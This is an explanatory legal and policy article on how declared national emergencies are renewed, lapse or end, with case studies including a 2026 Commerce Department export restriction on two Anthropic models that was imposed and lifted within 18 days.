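# Sunset, review and termination of declared AI emergencies

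## What a declared emergency is and how it can end

A state of emergency is a legal condition in which a government may use powers it does not have under ordinary law. Governments have declared emergencies over wars, epidemics, bank failures and foreign threats. An AI emergency would be one declared over a danger from artificial intelligence, such as a model that helps attackers break into power grids or one that its developer can no longer control. It might last for weeks or decades, depending partly on the danger and partly on the rules for renewing and ending the emergency, which lawmakers usually write before anyone knows what the danger will look like.

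In the United States, the *National Emergencies Act* (1976) sets the main rules. Congress passed it after a Senate investigation in 1973 found four emergencies still in force, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933. Under the Act, a president can declare a national emergency but must name the powers officials will use, and the emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

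### What a declaration does

A declaration creates no powers of its own. Congress has placed emergency powers in many other statutes (137 of them, by one count), and they become available only when a president declares an emergency. One lets the president divert existing defense money to military construction, and another lets the government recall retired Coast Guard officers to duty. A declaration doesn't automatically activate all of these powers, because Congress barred officials from using any of them until the president specifies the relevant provisions of law, either in the declaration itself or in a published executive order.

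Presidents most often cite provisions of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA. The US Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that, to use IEEPA, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the country and declare a national emergency over it under the 1976 Act. The president may then investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has any interest.

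President Trump followed this route on August 26, 2026, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), which responded to concerns about foreign-made equipment in the electrical grid. Willrich (2026) explains in *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* that the order lets the secretary of energy prohibit transactions with foreign entities that pose a national security risk. A similar order covering AI chips would work for some AI dangers, but less well for a danger that starts inside an American company. A training run in Texas on chips the developer owns involves foreign property only if a foreign investor or customer has a stake in it, and lawyers could argue for a long time about how large a stake is enough.

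Whatever statute it rested on, an AI emergency could involve several different measures. The government might order a developer to suspend a model that people already use, or to halt a training run before the model exists. It might control computing hardware by blocking chip sales or deciding which jobs a data center may run. It might also require companies to disclose information, such as test results or reports of security incidents. Some of these measures are harder to reverse than others. A developer can often restore a suspended model quickly, but it cannot recover the months lost to a halted training run, and a competitor abroad may have used that time. Disclosure is the hardest to reverse, because an official who has read a company's test results still knows what was in them after the order lapses.

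### Declaration, order and statute as separate clocks

Any declared AI emergency involves at least three legal instruments: the declaration, the emergency orders (the specific commands that officials issue under it), and the statute that allows both. Because each can have its own expiry date, or sunset, people can easily mistake the end of one for the end of the emergency.

The American tariffs of 2025 show how an emergency can outlast measures taken under it. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA gives the president no power to impose tariffs. The same day, Trump signed *Ending Certain Tariff Actions* (Federal Register, 2026), which stopped the tariffs under nine executive orders but left in force the underlying emergencies and every other measure based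 on them. A month later, he renewed the trade-deficit emergency past its first anniversary in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Trade Practices* (Federal Register, 2026). Although the best-known orders under that emergency had ended, the declaration could still support any other measure that IEEPA allows.

AI policy has already involved a declared emergency in a small way. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list from a law and policy institute at New York University, records that President Biden's AI executive order of October 2023 amended the emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. President Trump revoked the AI order on January 20, 2025, but the cyber emergency remained in effect, and he renewed it in March 2026.

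A declaration can also end while some of its effects continue. When a president or Congress terminates an emergency, officials must stop using its powers, but there are exceptions for unfinished proceedings, cases about earlier conduct, and penalties already incurred. So a developer that kept training through a halt order in May could still face a penalty after the emergency ended in June. The subsection under which an emergency lapses if it isn't renewed doesn't include these exceptions, which leaves some room for argument about what survives a lapse.

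Congress can give an emergency law its own expiry date, which is the time limit people notice least. After that date, nobody can rely on the law for a new declaration or order. Congress can also end powers without ending the declarations that triggered them, as it did in 1976 when it allowed the powers flowing from all earlier general declarations to continue for two more years. The National Emergencies Act itself has no expiry date, and a later law overrides its rules only by referring to them and expressly superseding them. An AI statute that makes new powers available "during a national emergency" would therefore inherit the Act's rules on ending emergencies unless Congress expressly supersedes them. If the statute instead creates a separate kind of declaration, as public health law does, it will need its own rules for ending it.

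### Four ways an emergency ends

The simplest way to end an emergency is for the executive to terminate it. President Biden did this on March 4, 2024 for an emergency over Zimbabwe that dated from 2003. He could have let it lapse on its anniversary two days later, but an express termination puts the decision on record.

A legislature can also end an emergency. In the United States this takes a joint resolution that becomes law, so the president can veto it, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. Congress ended the COVID-19 national emergency by joint resolution on April 10, 2023, just over three years after Trump declared it.

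Courts can also end an emergency, though often only in part. Striking down a declaration removes the basis for every order under it, but a court may instead reject only the power the government used and leave the declaration standing, as happened with the tariffs. In *Learning Resources*, six justices held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Three of them applied the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of great economic or political weight must point to clear authorization from Congress, and they saw no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. An AI order that relied on a vague phrase to close much of an industry would probably meet the same objections. A ban on specific foreign dealings is easier to defend, because IEEPA's text includes "prevent or prohibit" but not "tax".

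Finally, an emergency can expire if the president does not renew it. In June 2000 President Clinton declared an emergency to protect Russian government property connected with a deal on weapons-grade uranium. According to the Brennan Center, it expired this way on June 21, 2013. The property remained protected because President Obama had declared a new emergency covering it a year earlier.

Unlike the other ways an emergency can end, running out of time requires no decision. An emergency's default is what happens to it when nobody acts. When President Truman declared an emergency over the Korean War in December 1950, the default was that an emergency continued, so this one was still in force in 1973, twenty years after the armistice. Trump declared an emergency over the electrical grid on May 1, 2020, in an earlier order on the same subject as the August 2026 order. Biden suspended the 2020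 order for 90 days on taking office, and the Brennan Center found no sign that any president formally ended or renewed the emergency. Under the 1976 Act, the lack of a renewal was enough to end it on its first anniversary. Under the older default, it would presumably still be in force.

Whether an emergency measure lapses or continues by default determines who has to act to change that outcome. Suppose a government has suspended an AI model. If the suspension lapses by default, officials must make a fresh decision to keep it, and perhaps give reasons. If it continues by default, the developer and its customers must persuade someone in power to lift it, and officials who don't want to be blamed for a later accident can leave it in place by doing nothing.

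If an emergency lapses automatically, a missed deadline can lift a restriction while the danger remains. The executive can usually fix this within a day by declaring the emergency again, whereas a legislature that wants to end a continuing emergency needs floor time and a majority, and in the United States may need two-thirds. Declaring again is a somewhat weaker remedy for AI, because if a developer used even a short gap to publish a model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, no later order could recall them all. That risk is a reason to put the deadline where officials will not miss it, and perhaps to treat the publication of weights separately, but it is a much weaker reason to let every emergency order run indefinitely.

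### The position in December 2026

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". The speech had no legal effect, so no agency gained power over any developer and there was nothing to renew or terminate. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can make the declaration under the National Emergencies Act, and that no vote followed.

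Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had proposed legislation that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The statute itself would impose the pause, without an emergency declaration. The bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. But Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and Curi (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* that Sanders would reintroduce the legislation in 2027.

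Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders allowed in his speech that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but would "rather be safe than sorry". That is a respectable argument for acting early, but it helps much less in deciding when to end an emergency, because we would expect a year without a disaster whether the precautions were working or had never been necessary.

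No president appears to have declared an AI emergency. The Brennan Center lists 91 emergency declarations up to June 24, 2026, and none is about AI. The list does not include Trump's main order on AI security, from June 2. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes that order as directing agencies to harden federal systems and to work with companies on AI security. The closest declarations on the list are the 2015 cyber emergency and a 2023 emergency over sensitive military and surveillance technologies in "countries of concern". Trump renewed the 2023 emergency for a year on August 3, and the Federal Register notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026), does not mention AI.

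The list closed before the August grid declaration and the White House's executive order of September 29, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), so any later declaration would not appear on it. But Sanders's demand in December would have been odd if an AI emergency had already been in force.

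## How the June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models were imposed and lifted

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, and Commerce dropped the requirement 18 days later. This is the closest the United States has come to an emergency order against an AI model, although the government declared no emergency. The requirement had no set end date, so the episode gives some evidence of how an AI restriction ends when officials and a company have to negotiate its end.

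### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

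Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, who decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved the decision soon after. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* attributes this account to The Wall Street Journal.

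At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a license for giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users, including Americans.

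### The legal tool

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a particular company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls, can impose a requirement this way immediately, without publishing a draft rule for comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the bureau had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

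The letter was based on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is in the export regulations and lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

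Neither provision requires a declared emergency, because Congress made export control a standing power. This let Commerce issue the order quickly, but it also meant that the limits in the National Emergencies Act never applied. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Export license applications, by contrast, go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review.

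The administration might instead have relied on IEEPA and an existing emergency over foreign threats to American information technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this legal basis would be even weaker, partly because IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials" and that emergency's order was aimed at imports.

Lawyers also doubted the legal route Lutnick chose. When someone abroad uses Fable 5, the model stays on its servers and only its answers are sent abroad. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the power already existed. The government could reply that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training another model on them.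 Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review called it a considerable stretch to treat access as a release of the technology.

No court decided the point. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

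### Two accounts of the vulnerability

The government said the danger was serious and Anthropic was slow to deal with it. Lutnick wrote that the models might reach foreign military intelligence users. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quoted a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness", and reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Kessler later testified that the order was based on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call from Amazon.

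Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws found with the jailbreak as minor and already known. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had asked the company to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

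Much of this depends on whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything that other available models did not. The public evidence favors Anthropic, which named the models it had compared, while Commerce released no evaluation with its order. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic itself. The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce office that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the order, because Kessler named the same office as the place where Commerce assesses such risks.

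### An order with no end date

Lutnick imposed the license requirement "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). No published account of the letter mentions an expiry or review date. Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply for a license, but he did not say publicly what would persuade him to grant one or to withdraw the requirement.

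On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the criteria for rescinding the order, the timeline, and who in the administration would decide, which suggests that Commerce had not published this information. A day later, Trump told Axios that he did not see Anthropic as a national security threat and that the company had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The order stayed in force for another 11 days.

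Meanwhile, the two sides talked almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners and reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first because Commerce could choose who used it. Officials had also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, a problem that a better filter on Fable 5 would not have solved.

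Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted at the time that it was not clear which changes had satisfied him. The same department imposed the order, assessed the danger and decided that the response was good enough, without needing the agreement of any outside body.

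### What Anthropic gave, and what came back

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments from Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. There may have been others, because *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) quotes Lutnick introducing the commitments with "Among other things". Anthropic announced that it would give the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and significant computing power for testing and research.

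Many of Anthropic's commitments go well beyond the flaw Amazon reported. Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and might have offered some of them anyway, but a company whose main product is offline indefinitely is in a poor position to refuse. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the press accounts of Lutnick's letter give an end date for the commitments. Frenkel and Swanson reported for The New York Times that Lutnick also kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke them or if circumstances changed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

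Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also stops more harmless requests, so some routine coding and debugging work went to an older model.

Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Commerce had removed the license requirement for everyone, but on July 2 Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access beyond the approved American organizations to its other partners at home and abroad, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Union had won an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. It could only presume that it would get the offer back.

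### What one quick ending can show

The restrictions lasted eighteen days, far less time than the Korean War emergency. An order without an expiry date can end quickly, so open-ended AI restrictions won't necessarily become permanent. But the next one may not end as quickly, because there were strong pressures to settle this one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares publicly at a valuation above $900 billion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions, and a long ban on a leading model could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. A small developer would have had less support. Anthropic could also address the complaint with a new filter, while a model that its developer can no longer control may have no such fix. The quick ending also doesn't show whether the order was needed.

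An expiry date might have affected the bargaining more than it affected the length of the shutdown. If the order had been due to lapse after 30 days and the talks had gone the same way, it would still have ended on June 30. But Anthropic would have known that Commerce had to justify an extension by mid-July, and could have resisted demands unrelated to the flaw. A developer with a weaker case might just wait for the deadline, so an expiry date probably needs to come with a power to renew the order if the evidence supports it.

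### Proposals for a defined process

Several commentators wanted Congress or Commerce to settle the rules before the next case. Just Security asked Commerce to publish the threat and the steps needed to remove it, which would not have required a new law. Rozenshtein argued that Congress should set standards and a defined process if Washington intends to switch models on and off. Anthropic objected to this order but supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) warned against expecting developers to make jailbreaks impossible, and an order that required this before it could be lifted might never end.

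The most detailed plan comes from Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. He proposes a new agency that could conduct a 72-hour emergency review of an acute threat and then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would check the finding, and the agency would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The agency would reserve emergency orders for acute threats, while a narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring.

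Seventy-two hours is very little time to judge a model that its developer has tested for months. Rasser answers that the agency would be checking one specific claim against tests it had already run. That seems reasonable for a reported jailbreak, but less so for a kind of danger nobody has tested for. The existing testing center has only about 30 staff, so it would need to grow in either case.

Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate before releasing a model. That threat may well make developers more cooperative, but they still have no way of knowing how long the next order will last.

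Under Rasser's timetable, the written determination on Fable 5 would have been due in mid-July, about two weeks after Commerce lifted the controls. His deadlines would have mattered most if the talks had failed, because Commerce would then have had to prove its case or let the models return.

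## Annual renewal by the president, and emergencies that last for decades

On March 6, 1933, two days after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt declared a national emergency and closed every bank in the country to stop depositors from emptying them. Banks began to reopen a week later, but the emergency lasted until September 14, 1978.

Roosevelt relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 wartime law that did not require him or any later president to say when the emergency was over. In 1973 his emergency was still in effect, along with three more open-ended ones. Truman had declared one during the Korean War. President Nixon declared another in March 1970 over a postal strike that lasted about a week, and it stayed in effect for eight years after the strike ended. He declared the third in August 1971, when he put a surcharge on imports to defend the dollar.

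A special Senate committee examined what these declarations allowed and listed about 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive branch extra powers in an emergency. Congress had passed them over several decades, often during a particular crisis, and few people knew how many there were. The committee concluded that Congress had never found a reliable way to give a president extraordinary powers and later take them back.

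### The one-year rule

Congress set a one-year limit on emergencies in section 202(d) of the National Emergencies Act, which the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) summarizes. To renew an emergency, the president must publish a notice in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and send it to Congress in the 90 days before the emergency's anniversary. Each renewal lasts a year, and the president can renew any number of times.

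The rule reversed the default that had kept the 1933 emergency going, but it requires very little of the president. He must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" before he can first use the sanctions law, IEEPA, but he can renew the emergency just by stating that it will continue. Section 202(d) does not require new evidence, an account of what the powers have achieved, or a vote for renewal.

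The president decides whether to renew an emergency and would lose its powers if it lapsed. A president who lets one lapse may also take the blame if something goes wrong afterwards, while renewing it takes only a short notice that few people will read. The White House often renews emergencies in batches. On March 24, 2026, Trump renewed the emergencies over South Sudan, malicious cyber activity, Russia and trade deficits, in notices that begin on pages 15511, 15513, 15515 and 15517 of the Federal Register.

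The Brennan Center's list, updated to December 2026, contains 90 emergencies declared under the Act, excluding two orders that only widened earlier emergencies. Of the 90, 39 have ended. Presidents ended 32, Congress ended one, and six lapsed at the annual deadline because nobody renewed them. Over the same period, presidents renewed emergencies roughly 800 times.

Even the six lapses are weak evidence that the deadline constrains a president. The 2009 emergency over H1N1 influenza ran out after a year, once the pandemic had faded. A second Iran emergency, from April 1980, expired after President Carter had already revoked its prohibitions. The uranium emergency lapsed in 2013 with a replacement in place. Biden inherited two of Trump's emergencies from 2020, over the electrical grid and critical minerals, and let both run out. Only the lapse of the sixth, over Hong Kong, had much effect,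 and Trump seems to have intended it.

A new president can end an emergency that the previous one has just renewed. Trump renewed his emergency at the Mexican border on January 15, 2021, and Biden ended it five days later. Biden renewed an emergency over violence in the West Bank on January 14, 2025, and Trump ended it six days later. Conditions in either place cannot have changed much in under a week, so the renewals reflected who was president more than how much danger there was.

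### Iran, from 1979 to 2026

The oldest emergency still in force began on November 14, 1979, when Carter froze the Iranian government's property ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981 under agreements that also created a tribunal to settle claims between the two countries. Trump renewed the emergency for the 47th time on November 3, 2026.

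In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), Trump gave two reasons for continuing the emergency: "Our relations with Iran have not yet normalized", and the two countries are still carrying out the 1981 agreements. Trump (2025) and Biden (2024) had used exactly the same words in their notices. Trump's November 2026 notice does not mention the war with Iran, which the United States had entered since the 2025 notice and which was nearing its six-month mark in August, according to WPLG's *Trump warns of 'economic D-Day' against Iran* (2026).

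Both reasons are true, and the second has some legal substance, because claims between governments can take decades to settle. But neither describes a danger that might pass. Relations could stay abnormal for as long as the two governments are hostile, and a president could keep citing the agreements while any claim remains unsettled. Congress can't learn much from the text each year if it stays the same in peace and in war.

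President Clinton declared a separate emergency concerning Iran in March 1995, over the development of its oil industry. Later presidents attached many sanctions to this emergency. Trump renewed it on March 2, 2026, in a notice that cites Iran's missiles and other weapons (Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, 2026). Ending the 1979 emergency would therefore leave a large part of the sanctions on Iran in place.

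### How many are in force, and how old they are

Based on the Brennan Center's list, 51 national emergencies were in force in early December 2026. This count removes the Hong Kong emergency, adds the grid emergency that the White House declared in August, and assumes that Trump renewed the others that came due after the list closed in June. The total is 48 if three tariff orders from February 2025, over drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, are treated as part of the border emergency.

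The median age of the 51 emergencies is about eight years, or about ten by the smaller count. Twenty-four are more than ten years old, and 13 of those are more than 20. Trump has declared 12 of the 51 since January 2025, which lowers the median.

These ages overstate how long a new emergency is likely to last, because they exclude the emergencies that ended quickly. The 39 that have ended lasted a median of about three years. But some of those ended only formally. In November 1994, Clinton revoked two emergencies over weapons proliferation and replaced them with a single new one, which is still in force.

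Between 46 and 48 of the 51 emergencies rest on IEEPA. The count is uncertain because the Brennan Center does not mark the energy and border emergencies of January 2025 as exceptions, though it probably should. The proportion was about the same in April 2022, when Casey and Wilhelm (2022), of the Congressional Research Service, counted 37 of 40. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the number of ongoing IEEPA emergencies has climbed steadily since the mid-1980s, and faster over the past two decades.

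The design of IEEPA is a large part of why these emergencies last for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024) describes how the law grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act and became central to American sanctions policy. A president can use IEEPA only during a declared emergency, so a 20-year sanctions program under it requires a 20-year emergency. "Emergency" has become a technical term for the legal basis of sanctions, and officials who renew one may not be claiming that anything urgent is happening.

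Emergency declarations outside IEEPA used to be rare. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts only five before 2019, all responses to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. She argues that Trump broke with this restraint in 2019, when he declared an emergency to pay for a border wall without any sudden crisis at the border.

A sudden event can still produce a very long emergency. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, reported its latest renewal this September. The emergency lets the president call up reservists and gives the armed forces more freedom over the number of officers. These powers are convenient for running a large military, which may be reason enough to keep them long after the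 attacks.

An AI emergency could follow either pattern. If it mainly restricted foreign buyers of chips or foreign users of models, it would resemble a sanctions program and face little domestic pressure to end. Most long-running emergencies fall on foreign officials and companies, who have little support in Congress. An emergency that closed American data centers would have powerful domestic opponents from the first day, as Anthropic's 18 days showed on a smaller scale. It might well end sooner for that reason, whether or not the danger had passed.

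### The case for keeping them

The best argument for long emergencies is that sanctions need continuity. A foreign official has more reason to bargain if he expects sanctions to last than if he can wait for them to lapse next summer. Much of that pressure would disappear if every program had to be justified from scratch each year. Banks and exporters also need to know which dealings will still be illegal next year.

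Trump declared a national emergency over Hong Kong on July 14, 2020, after China imposed a national security law on the city, and used it to sanction officials. The emergency expired on July 14, 2026. China's commerce ministry, in *Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Decision Not to Extend Hong Kong-related National Emergency*, connected the decision to commitments that American negotiators made on Hong Kong during trade talks in Madrid. The State Department confirmed that Trump "allowed the national emergency to end", but said that his 2020 order otherwise remained in effect, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO.

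Three days after the lapse, the Treasury Department took nine of the 48 sanctioned people off its lists. It moved the other 39, including Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, to a less restrictive list. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. McGovern (2026), members of Congress explained that sanctions on the nine had rested only on the emergency, so Treasury had no discretion to keep them. The other 39 also fell under the Hong Kong Autonomy Act, an ordinary statute, as Baker McKenzie (2026) noted. The law firm added that property Treasury had blocked before July 14 stayed blocked, so some effects of an emergency can outlast it.

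The members of Congress objected that the lapse raised "serious questions about the durability of U.S. policy toward Hong Kong" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna, McGovern, and Meeks Lead Colleagues*, 2026). Their complaint supports the argument for continuity, but the details suggest that legislation is a better way to get it than a president's emergency. The sanctions Congress had written into law lasted. The other nine depended on the emergency, and they looked just as permanent for six years, until the president had a reason to drop them.

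Ordinary law has drawbacks too. Congress would need to legislate separately for dozens of countries and conflicts, and statutory sanctions are hard to lift when a president wants to trade them for something. When a danger moves fast, it makes sense to let the president act first and have Congress follow. This supports an emergency of a year or two while lawmakers prepare a statute, but it doesn't explain why 13 emergencies have lasted more than 20 years.

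Defenders can also cite Congress's silence as evidence of consent. Congress receives a notice of every renewal, and the Act requires both chambers to consider ending each emergency every six months, yet only the COVID-19 emergency has ever ended by a vote of Congress. But because a president can veto a termination, Congress may be silent either because it approves or because it lacks the two-thirds majority to override a veto. Silence would be better evidence of consent if an emergency needed Congress's approval to continue, as several reform bills propose.

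Repeated renewal also makes it hard to say what success would look like. EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026) reported on December 3 that the White House had just renewed the 2021 emergency over the global drug trade for another year, although overdose deaths had fallen by 14% and fentanyl deaths by 22%. The renewal may be right, since many people are still dying and the sanctions may have contributed to the fall. Yet a rise in deaths would surely have led to renewal too, and without a stated target it is hard to think of a figure that would have ended the emergency.

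### The cyber emergency of 2015

Two of the emergencies in force already relate to AI. Obama declared the older one on April 1, 2015, so that the Treasury could block the property of people behind serious cyberattacks from abroad. Presidents have since amended it five times, and its purpose has changed somewhat.

In January 2021, on his last full day in office, Trump used the national emergency over hacking to begin work on rules that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Biden's AI order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to propose that these companies also report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The hacking emergency had become a legal basis for monitoring who trains AI models, although no one had declared an AI emergency. It is still in force now that Biden's order has ended, so a president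 could use it to try again.

A president could therefore attach new AI measures to the 2015 emergency, provided they dealt with foreign cyber threats and stayed within IEEPA. The measures would take their renewal deadline from the older declaration. If he signed them in February, the next renewal would be due by April 1, perhaps before anyone had seen them work, and a notice about malicious cyber activity in general would be enough to continue them. That notice might give Congress no reason to think about AI. An AI order should have its own expiry date, because the declaration's deadline may have little to do with the AI measures.

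### The investment emergency of 2023

The second emergency deals with AI more directly. Biden declared in *Executive Order 14105* (August 2023) that "countries of concern" were using long-term strategies to develop sensitive technologies for their militaries and intelligence services, and that some American investment made the threat worse. The only such country he named was China, including Hong Kong and Macau. According to National Law Review, Americans must report some investments in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum information technology or artificial intelligence, and may not make others.

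The U.S. Treasury Department issued the program's final rule in October 2024, and the rule took effect on January 2, 2025, nearly 17 months after Biden declared the emergency. By then he had renewed the emergency once. The delay let Treasury take public comments on a complicated rule. But Congress can also hold hearings and pass a law in 17 months, so the need for speed is a poor explanation for using emergency powers here.

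When Trump renewed the emergency in August 2026, he wrote in the Federal Register notice that countries of concern "are exploiting or have the ability to exploit" American investments. The White House notices from Biden in 2024 and Trump in 2025 contain the same passage. The threat would be hard to end on those terms, because China would have to give up a long-term strategy and also lose the ability to benefit from American money. A president could renew the emergency even if no Chinese company had received a dollar that year.

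Congress has meanwhile put the program into ordinary law, as critics of long emergencies usually ask. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, became law on December 18, 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* describes the Act as largely meant to give the program its own statutory basis, so that it no longer depends entirely on executive orders. The Act changed nothing immediately, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Treasury has until March 13, 2027 to write new regulations, and the existing ones stay in force until then.

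Trump renewed the emergency for one more year in August, more than seven months after the Act, and his notice doesn't refer to it. A reasonable explanation is that he wanted to avoid a dispute over the existing rules, which Treasury wrote under emergency powers. If the emergency had ended, an investor facing a penalty might have argued that the rules ended with it, whatever the new Act says about them.

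The explanation will be weaker when the emergency comes up for renewal again, by August 9, 2027, about five months after Treasury's deadline. If the new regulations are in force by then and rest on the COINS Act alone, it will be hard to say what purpose the emergency still serves.

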